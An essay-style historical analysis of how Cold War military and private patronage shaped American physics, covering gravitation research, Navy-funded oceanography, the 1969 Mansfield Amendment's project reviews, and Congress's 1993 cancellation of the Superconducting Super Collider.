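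Bryce DeWitt's early career shows what this meant for a young theorist. He worked for the University of California's radiation laboratory on the physics of detonations and studied gravity as a hobby. In 1953 he spent an evening writing an essay for a $1,000 prize offered by Roger Babson, a rich financier who blamed gravity for the drowning of two relatives and hoped that somebody would find a material to block gravity. DeWitt's winning essay explained that the search was a waste of time and that young physicists would need outside encouragement to take up gravitational research.

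The essay led DeWitt to Agnew Bahnson, who had made his fortune in industrial air conditioning and dreamed of antigravity machines. Bahnson raised the money for an Institute of Field Physics at the University of North Carolina, which DeWitt ran with his wife, the physicist Cécile DeWitt-Morette. In 1957 it held a conference at Chapel Hill that helped persuade physicists that gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, were real. In *The Price of Gravity*, Kaiser and Rickles (2018) argue that Babson and Bahnson not only paid for research that few institutions would support but also helped bring its scattered researchers into a community.

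These patrons were no more neutral than the Navy. One of Babson's bulletins cited Jesus walking on water as evidence for gravity shields. But the physicists could bargain with Bahnson. Wheeler had the institute include in every statement a notice that its work had no connection with "so-called 'anti-gravity research'", and Bahnson pursued his own experiments separately. The institute also had only loose control over its fellows. Peter Higgs arrived in 1965 to study gravitation but spent his time on symmetry breaking in quantum field theory, a problem in particle theory.

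The comparison is useful for only a few years, because by 1957 the Air Force and the Defense Department were beginning to fund gravitational physics. Rickles (2021), in *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference*, adds that the Navy and the National Science Foundation also supported it. He thinks hopes of practical applications motivated much of the funding, and that a hoax had encouraged those hopes. The winners of Babson's prize in 1954 had suggested, without meaning it, that gravity could be converted into nuclear energy. So a defense agency could fund very pure theory, as Kevles would expect. But it may have done so because officials misunderstood the theory, which is compatible with Forman's account.

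Rickles believes that without this odd combination of patrons, ignorance and ambition, research on gravity would have lost decades. That seems too strong, since Bergmann's group at Syracuse was already at work and Wheeler was teaching relativity at Princeton. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957–1967* (2017) attributes the revival of experiments partly to advances in technology and partly to chance, using Dicke, another Princeton physicist, as its example. In a talk for the website Serious Science, Kaiser argued that politics had helped certain kinds of relativity research thrive from the First World War through the Cold War. If he is right, even research on gravity had no period free of politics to serve as a baseline.

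Private patrons could also matter so much in gravitation research because theory is cheap. The $5,000 that the Martin aircraft company gave DeWitt's institute counted as a considerable sum. Stanford wanted $78 million for its accelerator, which was more than a fortune made in air conditioning could have covered. The case of gravitation therefore shows that American physicists were neglecting at least one good subject, but not what particle physics would have become under private patrons.

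### Physics in other countries

DeWitt's count of his own field allows a rough comparison with Europe. In December 1955 he found seven academic institutions with research projects on gravitation, four of them American (Syracuse, Princeton, Purdue and North Carolina) and three European (Cambridge, Paris and Stockholm). Gravitation was not flourishing in Europe either, though physicists there depended much less on American defense contracts, which suggests that the contracts were not the whole reason for the neglect. But American physics was already very large, with more than fifty universities awarding doctorates, so although Europe had fewer centers, they may have been a larger share of its physics.

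European physics was also becoming a less independent comparison. For the Chapel Hill conference, Joshua Goldberg, who managed the Air Force's funding of relativity, arranged free military flights for physicists from abroad, and participants came from eleven countries. He did the same for a follow-up meeting in Copenhagen that summer. Heyck and Kaiser describe a broader pattern in which science in other countries became more American while American science became more international, and they cite supporting studies of Western Europe, India and Japan. If American money and methods were changing physics in Stockholm, a historian who compares Princeton with Stockholm will underestimate their effect at Princeton.

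The Soviet Union kept more distance from the United States, but its state was also preparing for war. According to Wolfe, the two governments promoted opposite ideas of science. Soviet leaders celebrated planned research with practical results and had no place for abstract theory, so successful Soviet scientists learned to describe their basic research in "Communist code". American leaders promoted science as free of government interference while their armed forces were paying for most of it. Comparing what physicists in the two countries said about their work would therefore mostly show how each government wanted science described.

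Soviet and American physicists could work quite differently. The Moscow maser group relied more on theory than Townes's group did, even though Soviet doctrine favored practical results. Official ideas about science were therefore a poor guide to what physicists did.

The problem may extend to other sciences. *Science and Technology in the Global Cold War* (Oreskes and Krige, 2014) collects studies of many sciences and several countries. According to *John Krige*, the Huntington research library's page on one of the editors, the contributors found that the knowledge scientists produced bore some relation to the goals of the state under every political system. The book also describes changes in fields such as agriculture, biomedicine, ecology and meteorology. Biologists working in 1955 are therefore not an unaffected control group for physicists of the same year.

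### Oceanography and the Navy

If no science escaped, it may be more useful to compare physics with one that depended even more heavily on a single patron. For several decades the Office of Naval Research was the only patron of American oceanography. In her 2021 book *Science on a Mission*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes concluded that the Navy's money had affected the content of the work, for better and for worse.

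Oceanographers learned a great deal from meeting the Navy's needs. Submarine crews needed maps of the sea floor, and the Navy did not care why the ridges and trenches were there. But according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, mapping them helped scientists toward the theory that the earth's outer layer consists of moving plates. Sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, a zone where water cools quickly with depth, because temperature affects how sound travels. To explain the thermocline, oceanographers had to work out how deep water circulates around the globe. Oreskes credits the Navy with directing attention to a part of the ocean that almost everyone else had ignored.

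Secrecy slowed some of the same research, because the military classified evidence it had paid for. In their review of *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge explain that classified data on the sea floor could not circulate among scientists in general, which hindered the acceptance of plate tectonics. Some oceanographers got around the rules by publishing their maps at a coarser resolution, so that colleagues could see the overall shape of the sea floor but not the details.

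The Navy was much less interested in what lived in the ocean. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin*, a small Navy-funded research submarine, to look for giant squid. The search was not a priority for the Navy, and nobody photographed a live giant squid underwater until Japanese scientists did in 2004. By itself, this episode is weak evidence that military funding distorted science. Every funder turns down proposals, a civilian agency might have turned down this one, and Aldrich might have found nothing.

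The effect of underwater sound on marine animals is a better example of a neglected question. Oceanographers had spent decades sending sound through the sea but knew little about what it did to animals. When some of them proposed to measure ocean warming by timing pulses of sound over long distances, marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other marine mammals. The researchers had little evidence to answer them with and had to study the question first. The Navy's own equipment made much of the noise, so a patron with other interests would have had more reason to ask about it earlier.

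Oreskes also used *Alvin* for a comparison over time. The Navy wanted the submarine for underwater warfare and rescue, and it spent its first three years on such missions. Once other agencies began to pay for dives, scientists discovered hot springs on the ocean floor and communities of animals living around them. Oreskes writes that basic science followed the *Alvin* program instead of leading it. She also writes that scientists at first showed no interest in using the vessel, but Aldrich's proposal shows that at least one was interested.

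Oceanography gives clearer evidence than most of physics about questions that went unasked, because some of them can be named and dated. The nearest equivalent in physics is gravitation before 1955. But oceanography is an extreme case, since physicists, unlike oceanographers, could apply to several agencies.

### Research that patrons enable

Earlier historians had stressed how much research federal money enabled. Heyck and Kaiser cautioned them that patronage did not determine the outcomes of research. Three of the five essays they were introducing dealt with the human sciences, so the evidence for this point comes largely from outside physics.

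Forman's supporters can accept this, because his claim is about which questions physicists asked. The Navy influenced oceanography by funding studies of currents rather than squid. Describing a patron as enabling research also leaves out the research it declined to fund. The Navy's early program turned down about two of every three worthwhile proposals.

Heyck and Kaiser also concede that science became "more instrumentally oriented", one of the patterns they think held despite all the variety. The phrase covers more than lasers and amplifiers, including the use of interviews and formal methods to remake minds and societies. Still, Forman could use the concession, because it is close to his premise that physics moved toward techniques and instruments.

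Their emphasis on how much relations between scientists and the state varied is harder for Forman to answer. In the illustrative budget, a value of one-fifth for f could be the average of two fields, one in which nearly everyone had chosen his own problem and one in which hardly anyone had. A single verdict on American physics would then describe neither field. Forman's examples come from quantum electronics and solid-state physics, and his thesis is safest for those fields.

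Forman's side has one more reply, that much of the evidence historians use to judge whether a patron left researchers free comes from the researchers themselves. Oceanographers joked about painting their projects blue, which meant exaggerating their military value to please the Navy. Oreskes found that in retrospect they did the opposite, painting projects white by leaving out the military motives that had shaped them. Watkins and Ohnesorge conclude that where one institution dominates funding, it can change what scientists report about their own reasons, so their testimony cannot show whose values guided the work. Kevles's objection to a thesis that no behavior could refute applies here too. The proposals that patrons refused and what researchers did when money ran short are better evidence than researchers' memories of having been free.

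## The 1969 Mansfield Amendment and the revolt against defense money

In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research that had no direct military use. The law followed several years of protests, most of them provoked by the Vietnam War, in which students and scientists opposed military research in universities. Officials had to review thousands of projects and record which ones they dropped, and those records are better evidence than physicists' memories of how free they had been.

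### Protest in the universities and the profession

On March 4, 1969, scientists at MIT stopped their research for a day to discuss how the government was using science. Graduate students organized the event with a group of professors who called themselves the Union of Concerned Scientists. The professors wanted scientists to turn from military technology toward environmental and social problems. Like Forman later, they thought military needs had affected what scientists worked on, though they had mainly applied science in mind.

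The Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz proposed that the American Physical Society let its members vote on resolutions about public questions such as the war, but the members rejected this in 1968. Early the next year, Schwartz and others founded a separate group at the society's New York meeting, which became Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA). According to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, SESPA later took the name Science for the People, and its members challenged colleagues who worked closely with the Pentagon. In 1972, the society set up a Forum on Physics and Society, where members could discuss public questions without committing the whole society to a position.

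Students also protested against the defense laboratories at MIT and Stanford, the two universities in Leslie's study. In April 1969 they occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days, and the university agreed to end classified research on campus. At MIT the main target was the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. According to Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*, Columbia separated from its Electronics Research Laboratory in 1967, Stanford separated from the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and in 1972 MIT gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory and the University of Michigan gave up its Willow Run Laboratories, where researchers had invented laser holography.

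MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory. The laboratories that left became independent organizations and could keep working for the same sponsors, so the separations changed who employed the researchers more than what they studied. Michigan's physicists may have lost more, since Willow Run had been a center for new work in optics.

Critics of the Jason advisers were angry about a 1966 study. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a booklet by Schwartz's Berkeley group, is openly hostile to Jason, but it describes the study in detail through long quotations from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's leaked history of the war. Forty-seven scientists met under Jason's auspices and concluded that bombing North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on its ability to fight in the South. They proposed instead a barrier of mines and sensors across the supply routes. Acoustic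 detectors would pick up trucks and exploding mines, and patrol aircraft would call in strikes. The scientists put the cost at about $800 million a year.

Kevles could cite the finding about bombing, because the scientists told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that his policy was failing. But McNamara had asked them to look into a barrier, and they answered with a plan for a new kind of weapon system.

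By 1972 the dispute had reached physics meetings in Europe. That June the physicist Murray Gell-Mann came to Paris to lecture on elementary particles, and young scientists who wanted to hear about Jason drove him out of the Collège de France. He told them, "I am not free to answer." In Trieste about 300 people denounced five Jason physicists, including Townes and Wheeler, as war criminals. At a summer school in Italy, about sixty scientists, most of them European, signed a statement condemning colleagues who had willingly taken part in the war. Americans were less willing to sign. When the statement circulated at a large physics meeting in the United States, 21 of more than 700 people did, and most of them were European.

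Gell-Mann's critics objected to his work for the Pentagon, not his theory of particles, so the protests against Jason are more useful for understanding physicists' responsibilities than the content of physics.

### "Direct and apparent"

Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, objected instead that university scientists should not depend on the military for as much money as they got from the civilian National Science Foundation. According to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, he said the Defense Department planned to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities did, while the foundation would have $277 million.

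Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the military procurement authorization act for fiscal year 1970, barred the Defense Department from funding any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield suggested that by the middle of 1971 the military should fund no more than a quarter as much academic research as the NSF. At the NSF's planned budget, that would have cut the military's academic research funding by more than three quarters, to about $69 million. Congress could give the NSF the difference or let total funding fall, which he said "would not be a national calamity".

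John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, disputed Mansfield's figure, saying it included a good deal of applied and classified work. His office had already told the Senate that the department supported only relevant research and did not expect to need a new kind of review. Mansfield replied angrily that Congress did not "enact futile gestures". On December 2 the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, ordered managers to write a plain statement of each project's military purpose and end any project that had none. The department also asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider examining the doubtful cases, but the academy did not want to judge research by its usefulness to the military.

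The strict test lasted one year. The next authorization act, *Public Law 91-441*, became law in October 1970 and required only a potential relationship to a military function, in the opinion of the secretary of defense. Officials no longer had to be able to point to an existing link; it was enough for the secretary to think one might turn up, as he reasonably could for almost any branch of physics.

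### What the services dropped

At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Defense Department had applied the first test. According to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the department reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, or 6.5 percent. The Navy dropped 219, the Air Force 151 and the Army 64. ARPA passed all 403 of its projects.

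Only 220 of the disqualified projects had funds for fiscal year 1970, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the $379 million available for basic research. The services had already committed most of the $8.8 million, so they canceled only $2.2 million in planned spending. But one year's figure understates the loss. The 72 Air Force projects in this group had $3.9 million for 1970 and had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have continued.

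Physics and astronomy lost far more than their share, as GAO's figures for the fields it examined show:

| Program | Projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force nuclear physics | 27 | 26 | 96% |
| Navy nuclear physics | 52 | 29 | 56% |
| Navy astronomy and astrophysics | 31 | 13 | 42% |
| Navy general physics | 200 | 47 | 24% |
| Army physics | 162 | 21 | 13% |
| All basic research | about 6,600 | 434 | 6.5% |

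The three Navy programs together lost 89 of 283 projects (31 percent), while the rest of the Navy's basic research lost 130 of about 2,200 (6 percent). In April 1970 the Navy decided to end its programs in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics, which it considered too broad to meet the test.

The result depended heavily on who was judging. Neither Congress nor the Pentagon had defined "direct and apparent", and officials told GAO that nearly any project could look relevant "by use of the proper phrases". In the Navy's general physics program, the scientific officers closest to the work disqualified 5 of the 200 projects, while their superiors disqualified 47. The Chief of Naval Research said he had dropped the projects that seemed to him several steps removed from the Navy's needs. He also thought the Navy's nuclear physicists should study how to control fusion on earth, not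 the energy sources of the universe.

The Air Force's astronomers were luckier. A review team drawn from other sciences rejected 88 of their projects, but a senior official restored 73 because he thought the team had not understood how astronomy could help with communications and surveillance. He may have been right, since specialists can see uses that outsiders miss, but the officers who saw the most uses had often been running the programs themselves.

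Some of the dropped work had gone on for years without any clear military purpose. The Navy had spent about $4.6 million over fifteen years on locating radio sources in the sky, partly in the hope of new navigation systems. The Army had supported research on Riemann surfaces, a topic in pure mathematics, for sixteen years, although its own laboratories had written that they had no direct use for it.

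### Where the projects went

Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, told Physics Today that the department would ask the NSF or another agency to take over good projects that had been disqualified and would cancel poor ones. GAO reported that the NSF's budget request for 1971 included extra money to continue good projects that defense and other agencies had dropped. In June 1970 Foster's office told GAO that it hoped to transfer suitable programs to the AEC and the NSF.

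A larger transfer came in 1972, when the NSF took over ARPA's interdisciplinary materials laboratories at twelve universities. Piore had named the Defense Department's materials laboratories as an example of how federal money had changed research. ARPA had passed everything it supported on the relevance test, so failing the test was not the reason for the transfer. ARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed all its projects in late 1967 and early 1968 to turn the agency toward research with a large military payoff.

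### The budget squeeze

Defense money for physics was already shrinking when Congress passed the amendment. According to Hecht, the government stopped spending on new research buildings early in 1967, as the cost of the war rose. Pentagon auditors had found that basic research gave a disappointing return, and members of Congress complained that a few elite universities got too much of the money. The Defense Department had also stopped supporting high-energy physics before the amendment.

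The department's reported spending on physics was modest by then. MacArthur told Physics Today that it had spent $39.2 million on clearly identifiable basic physics in fiscal year 1969 and had planned to spend $38.5 million in 1970. The NSF spent about $32 million on basic physics in 1969. These totals cannot be compared with Forman's percentages because they exclude the AEC and any solid-state physics done under headings such as materials or electronics. But a physicist who applied to the Defense Department and the NSF in 1969 could choose between funders of similar size, which few physicists had been able to do in 1954.

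The department's total planned 1970 budget for basic and applied research was then cut by 13 to 15 percent. MacArthur expected this to cost more than the amendment would, and GAO's later count supports him. Thirteen percent of the $379 million for basic research alone would have been $49 million, more than five times the $8.8 million for disqualified projects.

The decline continued long after the first review. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, found that defense funding of university research in all fields fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. They attribute the decline to political pressures, a much broader cause than the amendment. The disqualified projects can account directly for only a small part of the fall, and the strict test had been gone for years by the time funding reached its low point.

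The amendment probably had more effect through officials' later decisions than through the projects the services canceled. Early in 1970 the Air Force added a similar test to its regulations, requiring every new project to have a "direct and coherent relationship" to an Air Force function. An officer who had just spent a winter defending astronomy to his superiors had good reason not to fund more of it. Nobody can count the proposals that physicists didn't send because they expected a refusal, so the amendment's full effect lies somewhere between the small sum that the services canceled and the large fall in funding that followed.

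### Military research or military descriptions

More than nine in ten projects passed a test that required a direct military use. Either most of the research was close to military needs, or officials had learned to describe it that way.

The Air Force had long been writing such descriptions. GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program* (January 1971) examined the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funded mostly university work. In 1954 President Eisenhower had ordered agencies other than the NSF to support basic research only in areas closely related to their missions. According to the office's official history, its chief thought the program had to go on as before, and the office solved the problem with "a skillful exercise in semantics".

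The auditors printed some of the results. A summary of a $96,000 project on quantum field theory said that breakthroughs in weapons technology would require a better understanding of matter. Another summary justified $4.2 million for low-energy nuclear physics as the basis for future "special weapons and energetics". A third, on very energetic cosmic rays, mentioned no military use. The claims for research on gas lasers were more specific, since better lasers could plainly help with communications and radar.

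Air Force staff prepared these summaries for their annual reviews, so the summaries need not have affected research the way promises in the physicists' own proposals might have. ARPA sometimes had its contractors help write such statements, so the physicists it funded may have been more aware of them.

The auditors also concluded that about half of the office's projects in 1968 and 1969 were what the office called pioneering research, meaning it could not forecast their usefulness with any certainty. In the 1970 review the Air Force dropped only about 10 percent of the office's projects. If the mix had not changed, at least 40 percent of the projects passed as directly relevant even though the office could not forecast their use with any certainty. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were generous. The work may still have been useful to the Air Force, since the office also counted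 its gas laser research as pioneering.

Supervision was loose as well. One group received $178,000 for equipment to help build 100 stations for detecting cosmic-ray showers. It built 34 and spent part of the money on salaries, and the Air Force said it was satisfied. A university with an astrophysics grant wrote that its detailed projects would change with "student and faculty interest". GAO treated both cases as bad management, but they are also evidence that physicists had freedom to follow their own interests. The Air Force objected that the auditors had not chosen their 46 projects at random, so these cases are better evidence of what could happen under a contract than of how often it happened.

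### What Forman and Kevles should have predicted

By Forman's account, officers had spent twenty years choosing physics for its usefulness, so most projects should have passed the amendment's test without strained justifications, and the failures should have been in subjects far from devices. By Kevles's account, physicists had been using military money for their own purposes. A strict reviewer should then have found a good deal of physics with no direct use, and sympathetic officers should have written justifications that saved much of it.

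The high pass rate fits either account, but the details favor Kevles. Navy officers and their superiors disagreed about 42 of the 200 general physics projects, and the superiors could find no direct use for nearly a third of the work in the three Navy programs. Physicists presumably chose that work themselves, so its share gives a rough minimum for f, the fraction of defense money in the illustrative budget that paid for work physicists would have chosen anyway. If the projects cost about the same, f was at least 0.3 for the Navy's physics and astronomy in 1970, and it would be higher if it included the projects that passed but that physicists would also have chosen. Forman's account requires f to be well below a half. But this estimate covers only one service at the end of the period and leaves out the AEC.

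Forman can still point out that the Navy kept three quarters of its general physics after a hostile review. It cut nuclear physics and astronomy most, while physicists working on lasers or electronic materials could justify their work more easily. The research that fared best was therefore the kind he thought military money had always favored. The Chief of Naval Research also said openly which nuclear physics he preferred, which put direct pressure on the choice of problems.

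The two accounts differ more about what should have happened once the money was gone. If military funding had kept physicists on military subjects, they should have gone back to other questions, but if it had mostly expanded the physics they already wanted to do, there should just have been less physics.

Gross and colleagues found that the cuts in defense funding led to fewer university scientists, fewer PhDs and less research in the fields they studied. Young scientists whom the Defense Department had funded in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. The fall in physics doctorates had other causes too, including the end of student draft deferments. By Hecht's figures, physics publications grew about 12 percent a year between 1945 and 1971, but only about 3 percent a year afterward.

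Those who stayed in physics also did not return in any obvious way to older questions. Hecht reports that some physicists from the hardest-hit fields moved into optics, where lasers and fiber optics were growing fastest. This counts against the idea that military money alone had kept physicists working on devices. But companies wanted such people, and few sponsors were offering new money for gravitation or nuclear theory. Because physicists had less money in the 1970s, the decade doesn't show what they would have done with the same amount from a different patron.

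The materials laboratories come closer to that test, because the same universities kept the same kind of laboratory when the NSF, a civilian agency, replaced ARPA, a military one. The laboratories continued to study materials. Kevles could say that the subject had been worth studying all along, and Forman could say that ARPA had already set its direction. Comparing the problems the laboratories studied before and after 1972 would be more informative than knowing that the field survived.

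The cuts also affected the military. Gross and colleagues found that fewer PhDs went to work in the defense industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defense patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined for a long time. University research had therefore been helping the military in ways that a project-by-project test could easily miss. It trained people, for example, which was one of the reasons Piore had given for the Navy's program in 1948. In that sense much of the work had served the military all along, though this kind of usefulness did not depend on which problems the physicists chose.

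## Physics after the Cold War lost its security rationale

The Mansfield Amendment hardly touched particle physics, because by 1969 the field depended on the AEC rather than the Pentagon. The Department of Energy, which later took over the AEC's accelerators, inherited an old argument for building them. Kevles's *Good-bye to the SSC*, adapted from his 1995 preface to a new edition of *The Physicists*, describes this argument as an insurance policy. Nuclear physics had once seemed impractical and had then produced the atomic bomb. If particle physics held a similar surprise, the United States wanted to learn of it before the Soviet Union did. The argument did not require anyone to name a possible weapon. It lost its force when the Soviet Union collapsed, and in October 1993 Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), the largest accelerator physicists had ever tried to build.

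### The Superconducting Super Collider

American particle physicists called for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in 1983. It would collide two beams of protons traveling in opposite directions around a tunnel more than fifty miles long. Each proton would carry 20 trillion electron volts, about twenty times the energy of a proton in the most powerful American accelerator, at Fermilab near Chicago.

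The physicists mainly wanted to find the Higgs boson. The Standard Model treats electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, as a single force at very high energies. Something must separate the two at lower energies and give particles their mass. Most theorists thought it was a field named after Peter Higgs, who had worked on the problem in the 1960s, and a collision with enough energy would produce the field's particle. The quarks and gluons inside a proton share its energy, so only about a tenth of a collision's energy can go into new particles, or roughly 4 TeV of the SSC's 40. Nobody knew the Higgs boson's mass, and the planners wanted to study collisions between quarks or gluons at energies up to 2 TeV.

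The Reagan administration wanted the machine for a different reason. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had just beaten the Americans to discovering the particles that carry the weak force. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told physicists on a federal advisory panel that he would support a far more expensive collider if they recommended canceling Isabelle, a troubled one under construction at Brookhaven. The panel accepted. Reagan endorsed the SSC in January 1987, and in November 1988 the Department of Energy chose a site near Waxahachie, Texas, which had promised a billion dollars toward the cost.

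### Costs and votes

The estimated cost roughly quadrupled in eleven years:

| Year | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $2–3 billion (very preliminary) |
| 1987 | $4.4 billion or $5.3 billion, depending on the source |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion |
| 1991 | $8.25 billion |
| 1993 | more than $11 billion |

Part of the increase came from engineers widening the opening in the magnets for the beams after Congress had already seen the proposals. The annual budget process also raised the price. When Congress provided less than the builders had planned for, the work took longer and the laboratory had to pay its staff for the extra time. President Clinton's first budget lowered the yearly cost by adding three years to the schedule. According to AIP's *New GAO Report Examines SSC Cost and Benefits* (1993), the General Accounting Office estimated that this would add at least $1.6 billion to the total.

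The Reagan and Bush administrations had assured Congress that a third of the money for the Superconducting Super Collider would come from outside the federal government. At the 1991 price, that was about $2.7 billion. Texas had promised $1 billion, and foreign governments would have to supply the rest. Kevles reports that by 1992 the only foreign pledge was India's, for $50 million in equipment and materials.

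Support in the House of Representatives collapsed between 1989 and 1992:

| Vote | To continue | To stop |
|---|---|---|
| House, 1989 | 331 | 92 |
| House, June 1992 | 181 | 232 |
| House, June 1993 | 150 | 280 |
| Senate, September 30, 1993 | 57 | 42 |
| House, October 19, 1993 | 143 | 282 |

The Senate saved the project in 1992 and tried again in 1993, but the House refused to give way, and a committee of both chambers ended it on October 21. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million, and crews had dug 14.5 miles of tunnel. Congress provided another $640 million for an orderly shutdown, the same amount the Senate had approved for a year of construction.

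The SSC would have lost in the House even if no new member had voted, because returning members opposed it by 200 to 111. The project's leading supporter in the Senate, J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, blamed the defeat on House members who had won election in 1992 by promising to cut spending, and the newcomers did vote against it by almost three to one.

### Kevles on the lost insurance policy

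In 1993 Senator John Warner of Virginia asked the General Accounting Office what the SSC would do for national security. GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) answered that it would bring no direct benefits, although unpredictable discoveries or new technology might help indirectly. The same could have been said of almost any accelerator the AEC had paid for. For Kevles, the important change was that indirect benefits were no longer enough. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding the SSC if the United States had been competing scientifically with a power like the Soviet Union and the project had strengthened national security.

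Kevles also compared votes on the SSC with votes on other subjects. Both liberals and conservatives opposed the project, liberals in greater proportion. Its supporters tended to be members who still voted for the Strategic Defense Initiative. He concluded that the SSC had become "a creature of Cold War conservatism" when most of Congress was moving on from the Cold War. The correlation suggests that the old security outlook still influenced some votes, but it cannot show how many members would have supported the SSC if the Cold War had continued.

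The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 made the loss worse. It set separate limits for defense and for other spending that Congress approves each year, including civilian research, and barred Congress from moving savings between them. Savings from a smaller Pentagon budget therefore could not go to physics, and every dollar for the SSC had to come from another civilian program. Many of the project's opponents in Congress objected to spending on it while Medicare, vaccination and education faced cuts.

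Kevles did not think Congress had turned against science, or even against particle physics. In the year it ended the SSC, it approved several new projects in high-energy physics. He compared the change to the 1890s. The earth sciences had received generous funding while the government was exploring and settling the West, but Congress cut it sharply once the frontier had closed and a depression came. National purposes other than defense can therefore also expand a science and later leave it with more scientists than the government wants. By the mid-1990s young physicists were applying by the hundreds for single faculty positions, and some theorists had left for Wall Street.

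### The account of Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb

The physicist and historian Michael Riordan wrote *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history of the SSC, with the historians Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb. In *A bridge too far* (2016), an article adapted partly from the book, Riordan lists the end of the Cold War among the main causes of the SSC's failure but puts more weight on the project's size. He thinks no single country, however rich, could have completed such a project.

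Fermilab already had accelerators, buildings and experienced staff, and Riordan and his coauthors estimate that building at a new site in Texas instead added about $2 billion to the cost. Politically, though, the government could hardly have given a project of that size to an existing laboratory without letting other states compete for it.

The new laboratory also needed engineers quickly and recruited many from the defense industry, which was shrinking as the Cold War ended. The engineers and physicists had different ideas about how to run a large project. They clashed because the laboratory lacked the kind of system for tracking costs and schedules that was standard in military construction. Energy Secretary James Watkins, a retired admiral who distrusted academic scientists as managers, brought in an executive from a construction company. By 1992 the physicists and engineers were working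 together better and the laboratory had a functioning cost system, but Congress had already decided that the project was out of control.

Riordan calls the choice of 40 TeV for the collider's energy mainly political, which would be evidence that politics can alter the content of physics. In 1989, when it became clear that a safer design would cost about $2 billion more, Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, proposed lowering the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the other physicists refused. They had good scientific reasons, since nobody knew how heavy the Higgs boson was. But a machine of about 20 TeV would also have been too close to what CERN could build in a tunnel it already had, and members of Congress would have asked why Americans didn't join the Europeans. If Riordan is right, international rivalry helped set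 the most important number in the design of an instrument with no military use.

This rivalry also made it harder to raise money abroad. The administration had promoted the SSC as a way to restore American leadership, so it was asking other governments to help pay for a project meant to put the United States ahead of them. In March 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, drafted a letter for Clinton to send to the Japanese prime minister, asking for a billion dollars. The National Security Council objected strongly, because the letter might suggest that the United States cared more about the SSC than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent it. Riordan uses the episode to show how much competition the project faced. It also supports Kevles, because the government's security officials now thought that helping Russia mattered more than building the accelerator.

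CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is the best comparison. Its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and it had a serious magnet failure in 2008. CERN still finished it, and physicists there found the Higgs boson at about half the planned collision energy of 14 TeV. CERN had an existing tunnel, experienced staff and commitments from more than twenty countries, and its governing council protected the project from yearly votes in national parliaments. The LHC shows that particle physics could get billions of dollars without a security argument, though only under very different institutions.

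The LHC also shows that rising costs alone don't kill a project. Thomas Kirk, the SSC's deputy director during its shutdown, told a 2001 panel that other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and were still funded to completion, according to Raddick's report for the American Physical Society. In the same week of June 1993 that the House voted against the SSC, it kept the space station, which had foreign partners, by one vote.

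Kevles therefore explains best why Congress lost patience with particle physics. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb explain why the SSC needed so much patience. Riordan thinks that a collider of half the energy, or a billion-dollar extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived the budget cuts. If so, the end of the Cold War reduced what Congress would pay for American particle physics but did not make the field impossible.

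### Anderson against Weinberg

Once the security argument had weakened, physicists had to explain in public why Congress should pay for one kind of physics over another. Two Nobel laureates, Steven Weinberg and Philip Anderson, gave the clearest answers. Weinberg, a particle theorist, wanted the SSC built. Anderson, the solid-state theorist who wrote "More Is Different", thought it would take too much money from other physics. Martin's *Fundamental Disputations* follows both through the hearings.

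Weinberg argued that if one keeps asking why things are as they are, the answers lead to the elementary particles. He told a Senate hearing in August 1993 that physicists had followed this chain as far as they could without the SSC. That March he had written in the *New York Times* that meteorology has no principles independent of the properties of particles. He admitted that particle physics would not help anyone forecast the weather.

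Anderson spoke next at the Senate hearing. When Johnston introduced him as an applied physicist, Anderson corrected him, saying, "I like to call myself a fundamental physicist as well." In 1991 he had told a House task force that large, complicated collections of matter follow new laws. He considered these laws consistent with those of particle physics, but independent of them and just as fundamental. He also asked what particle physics contributed to other sciences and to practical life in proportion to its cost. By his account, it received about ten times as much federal basic research money per physicist as other fields.

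Anderson and Weinberg disagreed less about nature than their testimony suggested. Anderson had accepted in 1972 that the laws of particles also govern metals, and Weinberg accepted that forecasters don't need to know about quarks. They disagreed about which kind of knowledge should be called fundamental, and therefore which should get the money.

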